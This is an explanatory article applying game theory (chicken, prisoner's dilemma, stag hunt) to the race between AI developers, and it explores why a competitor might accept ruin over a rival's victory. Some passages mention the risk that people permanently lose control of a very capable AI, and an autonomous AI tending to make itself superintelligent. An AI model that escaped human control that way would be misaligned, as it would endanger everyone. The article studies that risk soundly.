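# The game of chicken and the "king of the ashes" in competition between AI developers

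## What is a game of chicken?

The game of chicken is a model of a contest in which each of two sides wants the other to give way, but both suffer badly if neither does. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The name refers to a dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve is the "chicken", or coward. Bertrand Russell applied it to nuclear crises in 1959, and some writers now apply it to the companies and governments competing to build powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Each wants to build it first, and each may have reason to fear what happens if everyone goes at full speed. A related phrase, "king of the ashes", describes the most extreme competitor, who would rather rule a ruined world than come second in an intact one.

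### Two drivers

A game in this technical sense consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome overall, which can depend on pride and fear as well as money.

The players are the two drivers, and each decides whether to swerve or go straight without knowing what the other has decided. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other wins 1. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 10. These numbers match those in Otto von Guericke University's *Chicken Game Results*, a page for a student programming assignment, and are arbitrary except for their order. In each cell below, the first driver's payoff comes first.

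| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Labelling the four payoffs makes it possible to compare this game with others. T (temptation) is a player's payoff from pressing on alone, here 1; R (reward) is the payoff when both hold back, 0; S (sucker) is the payoff from holding back alone, −1; and P (punishment) is the payoff when both press on, −10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses the same labels. Any two-player game in which T > R > S > P is a game of chicken.

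A driver's best move is always the opposite of the other driver's, so each has to guess what the other will do. If the other driver is going to swerve, going straight gives a payoff of 1 instead of 0. If the other driver is going straight, it is better to swerve and lose 1 than to crash and lose 10.

Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The mathematician John Nash introduced the idea around 1950. If both drivers swerve, either could have gained 1 by going straight, and if they crash, either could have gained 9 by swerving, so neither outcome is an equilibrium. If one swerves and the other goes straight, neither gains by changing, because the driver who went straight would lose 1 by swerving and the driver who swerved would crash by going straight. Chicken therefore has two equilibria of this kind, and in each of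 them exactly one driver yields.

The drivers' positions are identical, so the payoffs don't determine which of them will swerve. Each prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. Threats, reputations and commitments matter so much in chicken because they can settle who swerves. A commitment is a visible step that removes one's own option to yield, such as throwing away the steering wheel.

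### Two neighbouring games

A small change to the payoffs gives a different game. If the drivers are in bumper cars, so that each loses only half a point in a collision, P is −0.5. That is better than the −1 for swerving alone, so going straight is now the best move whatever the other driver does. Both drivers go straight and get −0.5 each, though they would each have got 0 if both had swerved.

The prisoner's dilemma has the order T > R > P > S. In the usual story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, two bank robbers are held in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each a deal for confessing. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, but they both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. A prisoner can decide to confess knowing only their own payoffs, while a driver in chicken has to predict what the other driver will do.

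The stag hunt has the order R > T > P > S. Two hunters can bring down a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a shared stag is worth 2 to each hunter, a hare is worth 1 whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. These payoffs make T and P equal, but T is greater than P if hares are a little harder to catch when both hunters go after them. Here "pressing on" means going for the hare, and neither hunter is tempted to do it if they trust the other to stay with the stag.

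| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply if the other holds back | Best reply if the other presses on | Equilibria without random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Press on | Hold back | One presses on, the other holds back (either way round) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Press on | Press on | Both press on |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Hold back | Press on | Both hold back, or both press on |

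Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the order of S and P, that is, in whether a player would rather lose or crash, but this has large practical effects. Suppose one player could prove that they were going to hold back. In a stag hunt, that would solve the problem, since the other would then prefer to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma it would change nothing, and in chicken it would let the other player win.

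### Leaving it to chance

Two evenly matched drivers who cannot talk to each other have no way to agree on who yields, but each can choose at random whether to yield. A mixed equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities, and chicken has exactly one.

To find it, write q for the probability that the other driver goes straight. A driver who swerves gets 0 with probability 1 − q and −1 with probability q, which averages −q. A driver who goes straight gets 1 with probability 1 − q and −10 with probability q, which averages 1 − 11q. If either average were higher, the driver would take that option every time and would have no reason to randomise. In a mixed equilibrium the two must therefore be equal:

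−q = 1 − 11q, so q = 1/10.

The same steps with letters in place of numbers start from (1 − q)R + qS = (1 − q)T + qP and arrive at

q = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

T − R is what a driver gains by going straight against someone who swerves, here 1. S − P is what a driver gains by swerving against someone who goes straight, here 9. So each driver goes straight 10% of the time. Because they choose independently, the chance of a crash is 10% of 10%, or 1%. Both swerve in 81% of games, and one driver wins in the remaining 18%.

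If the crash is ten times worse, with a payoff of −100, S − P rises to 99. Each driver then goes straight only 1% of the time, and the chance of a crash drops to 1 in 10,000.

This follows from the balance that defines q. Going straight is still worth 1 if the other driver swerves. Against that, a driver weighs the chance that the other goes straight, multiplied by the harm of a crash. When the harm is about ten times greater, about a tenth of the chance is enough to deter the driver. This applies to both drivers, so crashes become about a hundredth as likely. Since each crash is only about ten times as harmful, the average loss from crashes falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per game, and the drivers are better off than when crashes were less harmful.

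All of this depends on the drivers judging correctly how bad a crash would be. Payoffs describe what players believe and care about, and a crash may be worse than they think. If a crash is really a loss of 100 but both drivers rate it at 10, they will each go straight 10% of the time and crash in 1% of games. Their average loss from crashes is then 1 per game, a hundred times what it would be if they had judged the danger correctly.

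The mixed equilibrium is also a poor forecast when the drivers differ, because each driver's probability of going straight has to keep the *other* driver indifferent between the two options. If one driver rates the crash at −100 and the other at −10, the frightened driver goes straight 10% of the time and the bold one only 1%, which is the reverse of what almost anyone would expect. The mixed equilibrium is probably best used as a benchmark for evenly matched players who cannot coordinate. If the same two drivers can both see a coin toss, they can agree that one yields on heads and the other on tails. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, they never crash, and each averages 0. When they randomise separately, the frightened driver averages −0.01 and the bold one −0.1.

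### From the highway to nuclear strategy

Russell compared the game to world politics in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959). He wrote that the governments of East and West had adopted what John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, called "brinkmanship", which means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster to make the other side yield first. Russell likened it to "a sport which, I am told, is practised by some youthful degenerates". In *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, Lackey (1984) searched prominent strategy books of the period for an earlier or independent use of the analogy and found none. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who used it in 1960, credited Russell.

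Russell blamed both sides for playing at all. He predicted that the game might go well a few times, but that statesmen would eventually come to feel "that loss of face is more dreadful than nuclear annihilation". The payoff for swerving alone (S) would then fall below the payoff for crashing (P). The game would no longer be chicken, because neither driver would have any reason to swerve.

Russell had once come close to that ranking himself. In an October 1945 article that Lackey quotes, he preferred "all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to worldwide domination by a government as evil as the Nazis. He proposed forcing the Soviet Union to join a new confederation of nations, by war if necessary. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time, so he was not yet contemplating ruin on both sides. Still, his article shows that a thoughtful person can prefer catastrophe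 to a rival's victory if they think badly enough of the rival.

Lackey points out that players cannot escape the game just by recognising that it is foolish. If a government plainly thinks it mad to hold firm, it shows its rival that the rival can safely hold firm. Lackey also faults Russell for never considering that large arsenals on both sides might make war less likely. The arithmetic of the −100 crash is a crude but somewhat persuasive version of that argument.

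States play chicken more than once. In a passage from *On Escalation* (1965) quoted in a review in The New York Review of Books, Kahn warned that the probability of war from "chicken" being "played once too often" might be very high. If each game carries a 1% risk of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in a hundred games is 63%. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 1%. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether the players stay frightened enough to keep the risk in each game low. Kahn doubted that they would, because after a while the danger could come to look less real than the prestige they were winning and losing.

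Kahn's wider theme in that book was escalation as a "competition in risk-taking". In the extracts collected in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter 2010), he argues that either side in a crisis can usually win by increasing its efforts, provided the other does not do the same. Each side is deterred mainly by fear of the other's reaction, more than by the drawbacks of the step itself. In essays collected in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling had already analysed threats that leave something to chance. Lackey concludes that such strategies work when one side uses them but end in disaster when both do.

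Chicken then became a subject of study in its own right. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published a book on the prisoner's dilemma in 1965 and an article called *The Game of Chicken* in 1966.

Biologists arrived at the same game by studying conflict between animals. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), John Maynard Smith and George Price asked why animals of the same species usually settle disputes by display instead of fighting to the death. In the version that later became standard, two animals want a resource worth V. "Hawks" fight for it and "doves" back down from a fight. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get V/2 each on average. Two hawks fight until one is injured and loses C while the other gets V, for an average of (V − C)/2 each. If C is greater than V, the payoffs are ranked as in chicken, and the formula for q reduces to V/C.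 With V = 2 and C = 20, each payoff is 1 higher than in the drivers' game, and q is again 10%.

Here, though, q can be the share of hawks in a population, and the animals don't have to calculate it. Hawks do better than doves and leave more offspring when their share is below V/C, and they do worse when it is above. Natural selection can therefore produce the same balance that game theorists derive, including the result that more harmful injuries mean fewer hawks. If the harm from injury is less than the value of the resource, P rises above S, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and hawks take over.

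### The competitors in AI

The most visible competitors in AI are companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. The American and Chinese governments also compete, since both see AI as a source of economic and military strength. Some of these competitors expect a very large prize. A system that could do most human work, including the research that goes into building better AI, might give its owner a lead that nobody else could close. Some of the same people also expect a danger to everyone, including the winner. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One fear is that people could permanently lose control of a very capable system, whoever built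 it, and that haste makes this more likely by leaving less time to find and fix problems. In the drivers' terms, these beliefs amount to a high T and a very low P. The value of S depends on a separate belief about how bad it would be to hold back and watch a rival win safely.

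## What does "king of the ashes" mean?

A "king of the ashes" is a competitor who would rather crash than watch a rival win safely. Such a competitor does not have the payoffs of a driver in chicken. The phrase began as an insult in a television drama.

### A line from *Game of Thrones*

*Game of Thrones* is a fantasy series about noble families fighting over a throne. In an episode that HBO first broadcast on 21 April 2013, the royal spymaster, Varys, warns the noblewoman Olenna Tyrell about Petyr Baelish, a courtier who may be trying to gain power over the north of the country through a young heiress. Varys says, "He would see this country burn if he could be king of the ashes," as quoted in Reactor's review, *Game of Thrones Season 3, Episode 4* (2013). Watchers on the Wall's *Game of Thrones Memory Lane 304* and Flickering Myth word the line slightly differently. The phrase has no settled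 technical meaning in writing about AI.

The idea is much older. In John Milton's *Paradise Lost* (1667), Satan decides after his fall that it is "better to reign in Hell, than serve in Heaven". Satan and Baelish would both rather rule a ruined place than be a subject in an intact one. Both preferences take the ruin as certain, but in AI it is usually a risk, so the phrase can fit several quite different competitors.

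### Preferring ruin, risking it or winning it

Taken literally, a "king of the ashes" is a competitor who prefers ruin to a rival's victory, and so ranks P above S. Competitors may have this preference because they mind ruin very little or because they hate the rival very much. In the game of chicken, a driver has it if they rate a crash at −0.5 instead of −10, or if they still rate a crash at −10 but rate losing at −20. Russell's statesmen, who came to dread loss of face more than annihilation, resemble the second driver. Formal models of AI races include this hostility as a number called enmity. Mild enmity is common in the industry. For example, according to Digital Journal's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), OpenAI's early backers acted partly from fear that Google would end up controlling AI. Enmity would have to be far stronger than that to make ruin seem better than losing.

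Other competitors hate ruin as much as anyone but will accept a high risk of it for a large enough prize. To describe them, suppose that two drivers who go straight crash only with probability r, and that otherwise a coin toss decides which of them wins. Winning is worth 1 and losing −1, so the outcomes without a crash average 0, and

P = r × (−10) + (1 − r) × 0 = −10r.

Swerving alone still gives −1, so P is above S whenever r is below 10%. If winning is worth 19 instead of 1, the outcomes without a crash average 9 and P becomes 9 − 19r. The driver will then go straight at any risk up to about 53%, while still considering a crash the worst outcome.

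Some people see the prize as enormous. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has compared the race for artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work) to the struggle over the corrupting Ring of Power in *The Lord of the Rings*. TelecomLive's *Sam Altman reveals why there's 'so much Shakespearean drama' between AI companies* reports that Altman thinks the goal of controlling such a system is driving extreme behaviour across the industry.

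In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the term "suicide region" refers to cases in which states keep racing even though catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. Such a state might prefer ruin to defeat, or it might only prefer a gamble to a certain loss. A government that would back down if ruin were certain might still accept a 60% chance of catastrophe for a 40% chance of something better.

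The phrase could also describe a race that destroys much of what the winner gains. *Game of Thrones* later provided an example in Daenerys Targaryen, an exiled princess with dragons and a claim to the throne. The Ringer (2019) recalled her vow not to be "queen of the ashes" when she seemed ready to reconsider it. In the next episode she burned the capital, and WBUR's reviewer (2019) wondered whether she would really "destroy the castle that she's pined for".

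AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI far more capable than any human, using the atomic bomb as a precedent. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with the bomb, which gave it unparalleled influence. But the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two.

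In the drivers' game, a spoiled prize means a lower T. If winning alone is worth only −0.5, swerving is better for a driver whatever the other does, so a competitor who foresaw the damage would have no reason to race. A competitor who doesn't want ruin could still end up with a spoiled prize by overestimating what victory will be worth. "Pyrrhic victory" already describes that mistake well, so "king of the ashes" is more useful as a name for competitors whose P is above their S, whether they would choose certain ruin or only a high risk of it.

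### One king and two kings

Suppose the first driver is a king of the ashes in the literal sense and rates a certain crash at −0.5, while the second is an ordinary driver who still rates it at −10.

| | Ordinary driver swerves | Ordinary driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **King swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **King goes straight** | 1, −1 | −0.5, −10 |

The king does better by going straight whether the other driver swerves (1 instead of 0) or goes straight (−0.5 instead of −1). The ordinary driver can work this out, and so swerves, losing 1 instead of 10. The game's only equilibrium is therefore for the king to go straight and the ordinary driver to swerve. The mixed equilibrium of ordinary chicken no longer exists, because nothing the ordinary driver does could make the king indifferent between swerving and going straight.

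So a lone king gets 1, the rival gets −1 and nobody crashes. The name is rather misleading here, since the king only has to be willing to accept ruin to win the prize intact.

That depends on the rival knowing that the other driver is a king. If an ordinary driver mistakes the king for another ordinary driver and goes straight 10% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, they crash in 10% of games, compared with 1% when both drivers are ordinary. The king still averages 0.85, but the ordinary driver averages −1.9. Kings therefore have good reason to make it known that they are kings, and ordinary drivers may gain by pretending to be kings.

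If both drivers are kings, they face the same prisoner's dilemma as the drivers of the bumper cars, so both go straight and get −0.5. But unlike bumper cars, which do little harm, the kings' cars collide at full speed. The kings mind the crash less than ordinary drivers would, but any passengers are hurt just as badly. The payoffs leave out the passengers, who represent nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would harm.

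Even two kings of the ashes would rather both swerve than crash, so each would accept a rule that forced both to swerve, provided that neither could break it. Only a competitor who preferred ruin to a draw, as well as to losing, would refuse.

In this model, safety is possible with one king but not with two, so the number of competitors matters. If each of two competitors independently has a 5% chance of being a king, the chance that both are kings is 0.25%. With ten competitors, the chance that at least two are kings is about 9%.

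### Extinction leaves no king

Human extinction would leave no ruler and no subjects. Even if people survived, a permanent loss of control over AI would take power from the race's winner along with everyone else. Baelish could hope for a throne and Satan had hell to rule, but a competitor who wants power and understands that the ruin would be total would see nothing to gain from it.

This is a good objection to the image of a power-hungry villain, but a competitor can still rate P above S for other reasons, such as the hope of surviving. Mitchell Porter, in an online forum, considers "asymmetric AI risk", in which most but not all of humanity dies. A war fought with new weapons might leave a winner among the few survivors. But Porter also argues that an autonomous AI, even one short of superintelligence, will tend to give rise to superintelligence, because that would make it more powerful.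 A reign over the ashes could then be short, unless the survivors managed to control what came next.

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, has discussed why the heads of AI companies are "reportedly building bunkers", in the words of The Singju Post (2026), which published a transcript of the interview. If the reports are true, those executives presumably hope to survive some disaster, but this is weak evidence that they expect to survive one caused by AI. Rich people in other businesses buy bunkers too, and someone who prepares for riots or a pandemic may not expect a bunker to protect them from a hostile superintelligence.

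A place in history might also seem worth a catastrophe. Herostratus is supposed to have burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus in 356 BC to become famous, and people still know his name. But he needed survivors to remember him. Someone who wants fame would gain as little from extinction as someone who wants a throne, unless they would be content just to have built the machine, or expect it to remember them.

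Some people don't regard extinction as ruin. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, thinks that superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (a way of training AI through rewards), said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Anyone who holds such a view has a high P, but it is less clear that they have a low S. If they think any superintelligence would be a worthy successor to humanity, a rival's would be as good as their own, and they would have little reason to race to be first. They would be a king of the ashes only if they still cared a great deal about who wins.

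Disbelief in the danger is probably more common than any of these. The same Jacobin article reports that Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, said in a public debate about extinction, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." An ordinary driver rates a crash at −10. If that driver thinks going straight against a rival carries only a 5% risk of a crash, the formula above gives a P of −0.5, the same as the king's, so optimism alone can make someone with ordinary wishes behave like a king of the ashes.

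### Why motives are hard to tell apart

Each of the four competitors below will race regardless of what the other does, because each ranks P above S. The last three think ruin is very bad.

| Competitor | Value of winning | Value of a rival's win (S) | Value of ruin | Believed risk of ruin if both race | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds ruin very little | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 100% | −0.5 |
| Hates the rival | 1 | −20 | −10 | 100% | −10 |
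| Badly wants the prize | 19 | −1 | −10 | 50% | −0.5 |
| Doubts the danger | 1 | −1 | −10 | 5% | −0.5 |

An observer who sees only that a competitor keeps racing cannot tell which row it belongs in. Offering a binding pause wouldn't help much either, because a competitor in any of the four rows would accept. Each would get 0 if both sides held back, which is better than its P.

The competitors would react differently to new evidence. If the two in the bottom rows became convinced that the risk was 60%, both would hold back when they expected the rival to race. The two in the top rows already expect certain ruin and race anyway. But this test works only if the observer knows what a competitor now believes. A competitor that keeps racing after an alarming discovery may have accepted the evidence and decided not to care, or may have found it unconvincing.

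Public statements are often ambiguous in the same way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Someone could write that because they preferred ruin to a Chinese victory, or because they saw hardly any risk of ruin. The rest of the essay suggests the second reading, since Andreessen also called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, but few statements come with that much context.

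Competitors also question each other's motives. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote that he did not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future". Such people may think a rival would build it anyway and do it worse, may want the rewards of winning, or may not believe their own warnings. Platformer, which quoted the remark, noted that the policy proposals in Zuckerberg's essay closely matched Meta's commercial interests. Competitors can benefit from how they describe the danger and each other, so their descriptions are not very reliable evidence of anyone's payoffs.

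A company or government may not have a single motive. A company's founder, for example, might want a place in history, its investors might doubt the danger, and its engineers might fear a particular rival. Together they can keep the company racing as steadily as a king of the ashes would, although none of them would choose ruin.

Varys also had an interest in the matter, because he wanted Olenna's help and Baelish was his enemy. The reviewer at Reactor nevertheless judged the accusation "definitely true", and had good grounds after watching Baelish scheme in private for more than two seasons. People outside an AI company rarely see its private dealings.

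## Is the AI race a game of chicken, a prisoner's dilemma or something else?

Commentators have called the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and, less often, a game of chicken. They are describing the same companies and governments but assuming different payoffs. Which game fits depends largely on how risky it would be for one competitor to race alone, and on how much danger a second would add by joining.

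### Two questions that settle the game

In the AI versions of these games, each competitor chooses between racing, which means building as fast as possible, and pausing, which means holding back. Two questions are enough to tell the games apart:

- If the rival pauses, is it worth racing? (Is T greater than R?)
- If the rival races, is it worth pausing? (Is S greater than P?)

| Worth racing if the rival pauses? | Worth pausing if the rival races? | Game | Result |
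|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Prisoner's dilemma | Both race |
| Yes | Yes | Chicken | One races and the other pauses, or they leave it to chance |
| No | No | Stag hunt | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race |
| No | Yes | Harmony | Both pause |

Harmony gets little attention because it causes no trouble. Two people in a small canoe are playing it when each is deciding whether to stand up. Neither wants to stand while the other is sitting, and each wants to even less if the other is already standing.

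The test assumes that a competitor prefers a joint pause to a joint race (R > P) and to pausing alone (R > S). The first assumption can fail. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay in the Yale Review of International Studies, includes a game called deadlock, in which both sides prefer a joint race to a joint pause (T > P > R > S). Both race, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but neither regrets it, so they have nothing to negotiate. Two companies that expected large profits from AI and saw almost no danger in it would be in deadlock.

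The two sides can also give different answers, as a king of the ashes and an ordinary driver do. The names in the table apply only when both sides give the same answers.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual argument that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma starts from the fear of being left behind. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two people who make it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race to superintelligence, because either side could break out of the agreement and gain a decisive lead. In 2026 Hunter Ash, a commentator on X, argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and deter an attack by threatening to strike back, but that building a very powerful AI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that paused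 would therefore have nothing to strike back with, and Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the trade-off between speed and safety in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence and receive a benefit, A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

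The table gives the resulting payoffs, with a worked example in which A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. These values are only illustrative.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Neither accelerates (R) | (A + B)/2 | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate (P) | (A + B)/2 − c | 5 | 3 |
| Its rival accelerates alone (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |

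Accelerating against a slower rival pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is the value of a head start. Here accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, and coming first is worth 8 more than coming second. The head start is therefore worth a quarter of 8, or 2. This is more than the danger when c is 1, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but not when c is 3, so the game is then a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The title of their report therefore covers only half of its conclusion, which is that the United States and China are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma if both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, and that cooperation can be stable if both think the risks outweigh the benefits.

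In this model, a country whose rival is accelerating always does better to accelerate too. It incurs c either way, and staying slow would only lower its chance of coming first.

### A stag hunt, if the danger is great enough

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses a similar model and draws attention to the other half of the result. Its author, who teaches philosophy, supposes that nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence, so both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps it under control, that side gains W and the other loses W. With probability q, the side that gets there first loses control, and then both lose D. If both race, each is equally likely to get there first, so apart from catastrophe they average 0. This gives

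T = (1 − q)W − qD

R = 0

S = −(1 − q)W − qD

P = −qD

Racing alone beats a joint pause only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which is the same as

q < W/(W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that probability and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of more than 50% is therefore right only for someone who thinks losing control of the future would be no worse than winning would be good.

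The author considers a ratio of nine fairly conservative, since catastrophe would mean a complete loss of human control and probably extinction. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If the ratio is nine or higher, they should therefore see little or no gain in racing against a rival that had reliably paused.

But they might not accept that ratio. A commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see a fast race as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. For that person, W might be as large as D, which would put the threshold back at 50%. The conclusion depends heavily on the ratio, which outsiders can't measure.

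In the post's model, the threshold also doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, so fear of a rival's victory, which is most of Ash's argument, can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

That is correct, but fear of a rival's victory still matters, because a stag hunt is safe only if the competitors trust each other. Suppose that W = 1 and D = 10, which puts the threshold at about 9%, and that the risk is 10%. A competitor that pauses is better off by 0.1 than if it had raced if its rival also pauses, but worse off by 0.9 if its rival races. It should therefore pause only if it is at least 90% sure that its rival will pause. At a risk of 20%, it needs to be only 40% sure, because racing alone is much less attractive. If losing is worth −3 instead of −1, the required confidence rises from 40% to 57%. So someone who dreads a Chinese or American victory may race out of distrust even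 in a stag hunt.

The race could also be a stag hunt because cooperation makes R large, rather than because danger makes T small, as in the post. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares global AI competition to a stag hunt because countries could gain more by cooperating on policy, governance and trade than by working alone. This argument would not persuade anyone who expects the winner to get a decisive and lasting lead, because that person thinks T is larger still. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) likewise calls mutual restraint the rational choice for both countries. That could be true in a stag hunt or in harmony, but in a prisoner's dilemma or chicken each side would want to break the agreement.

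### Why these models never produce chicken

A driver in chicken swerves because swerving prevents the crash. In RAND's model and in the post, pausing while a rival races doesn't reduce the danger, because the cost c and the probability q are the same whether one side races or both do. A competitor that pauses alone faces the same danger and also gives up its chance of winning, so the payoff when both race (P) is always higher than the payoff from pausing alone (S).

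A king of the ashes would choose a high risk of ruin over a rival's *safe* victory. The competitors in these models need not be kings of the ashes. They race because the rival's victory would be no safer than a joint race, and a person with ordinary wishes would do the same.

Abraham and colleagues discuss chicken in an appendix and call it generally unrealistic for AGI, partly because the slower country would have to be more likely to finish first. Their inequalities also imply that c would have to be negative, meaning that reckless development would benefit everyone. Their list of limitations includes a more realistic possibility, that two accelerating countries are more dangerous than one. They assume that one is enough to produce the whole risk, and they note that the game would change if a second added to it.

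### When a second racer adds danger

The post's model needs only one change to allow for this. (The extension is this reference's own and does not appear in the post.) Let q1 be the probability of catastrophe when one side races and q2 the probability when both do. Then

T = (1 − q1)W − q1D

R = 0

S = −(1 − q1)W − q1D

P = −q2D

Racing alone is worthwhile if q1 is below W/(W + D), as before. Pausing against a racing rival is worthwhile if

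q2 − q1 > (1 − q1)W/D.

The left-hand side is the danger a competitor adds by joining the race. With W = 1 and D = 10, any of the four games can arise, depending on the values of q1 and q2.

| Risk if one races (q1) | Risk if both race (q2) | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.45 | 0 | −1.45 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | 0.45 | 0 | −1.45 | −2 | Chicken |
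| 20% | 20% | −1.2 | 0 | −2.8 | −2 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 40% | −1.2 | 0 | −2.8 | −4 | Harmony |

If a solo race carries a 5% risk, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken when the risk of a joint race passes 14.5%. At that point, a developer whose rival races gets −1.45 whether it races too (P) or holds back (S).

The change to chicken can make the world safer, for the same reason that a worse crash made the drivers more careful. The risk of catastrophe is 10% in the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides race, and 5% in chicken if one side yields. If the two sides cannot settle who yields and choose at random, each races 45% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and the risk is about 6.5%. A joint race is now twice as dangerous, but it happens only about a fifth of the time. As before, the risk falls only if the competitors know the true risks.

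The game can be chicken only if a solo race looks worth its risk and a joint race is much more dangerous. If racing alone is worthwhile, q1D is less than (1 − q1)W, so (1 − q1)W/D is greater than q1. The second racer must therefore add more danger than the first one created, which makes a joint race more than twice as dangerous as a solo one, whatever the values of W and D.

One consequence is that the race doesn't become a game of chicken just because two separate AI systems can each go wrong. If each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%, slightly less than double. In the comments under the post, its author considers this case, in which even the loser's AI can cause a catastrophe, and finds that it leads to harmony when the risk is high. With W = 1 and D = 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if each system's risk is below about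 9%, a stag hunt between 9% and 10%, and harmony above that, so it is never chicken.

The competition itself must therefore make AI more dangerous, most obviously by causing haste. A company with no rival close behind can delay a release for months to investigate a strange test result, while a company that is two weeks ahead may feel that it can't. Governments in a close race might also sabotage or attack each other, and Abraham and colleagues count instability between great powers among the risks of acceleration. If these effects are large, q1 could be 2% and q2 could be 20%.

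On the other hand, the main problem might be that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, however long they spend on it. Then a solo race would be nearly as dangerous as a joint one, and chicken would be impossible. People thus disagree about which game the AI race resembles partly because they disagree about where the danger comes from. Those who blame haste have reason to take chicken seriously. Those who think the technical problem is very hard should expect a stag hunt, and those who think it is fairly easy, with or without haste, should expect a prisoner's dilemma. Haste probably matters a good deal, but it is hard to say whether it more than doubles the risk.

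Hostility also matters, because the more a competitor hates to lose, the more danger it takes to make that competitor yield. In the example with a 5% solo risk, losing is as bad as winning is good, and chicken begins when the joint risk passes 14.5%. That threshold rises to about 26% if losing is three times as bad, and falls to about 10.5% if losing is only a fifth as bad.

*A Theory of International AI Coordination* gives a different reason to expect chicken to be rare. Its example is two countries that have each built a superintelligence but not yet released it, and don't know whether it will help or harm them. The essay argues that such a moment would be brief, while countries developing a technology have continual opportunities to coordinate. But chicken can last long enough for the players to communicate. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, one of the essay's own examples, the two governments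 exchanged messages throughout the thirteen days. Two competitors can also spend years in a race that each wants the other to leave.

### A model with two thresholds

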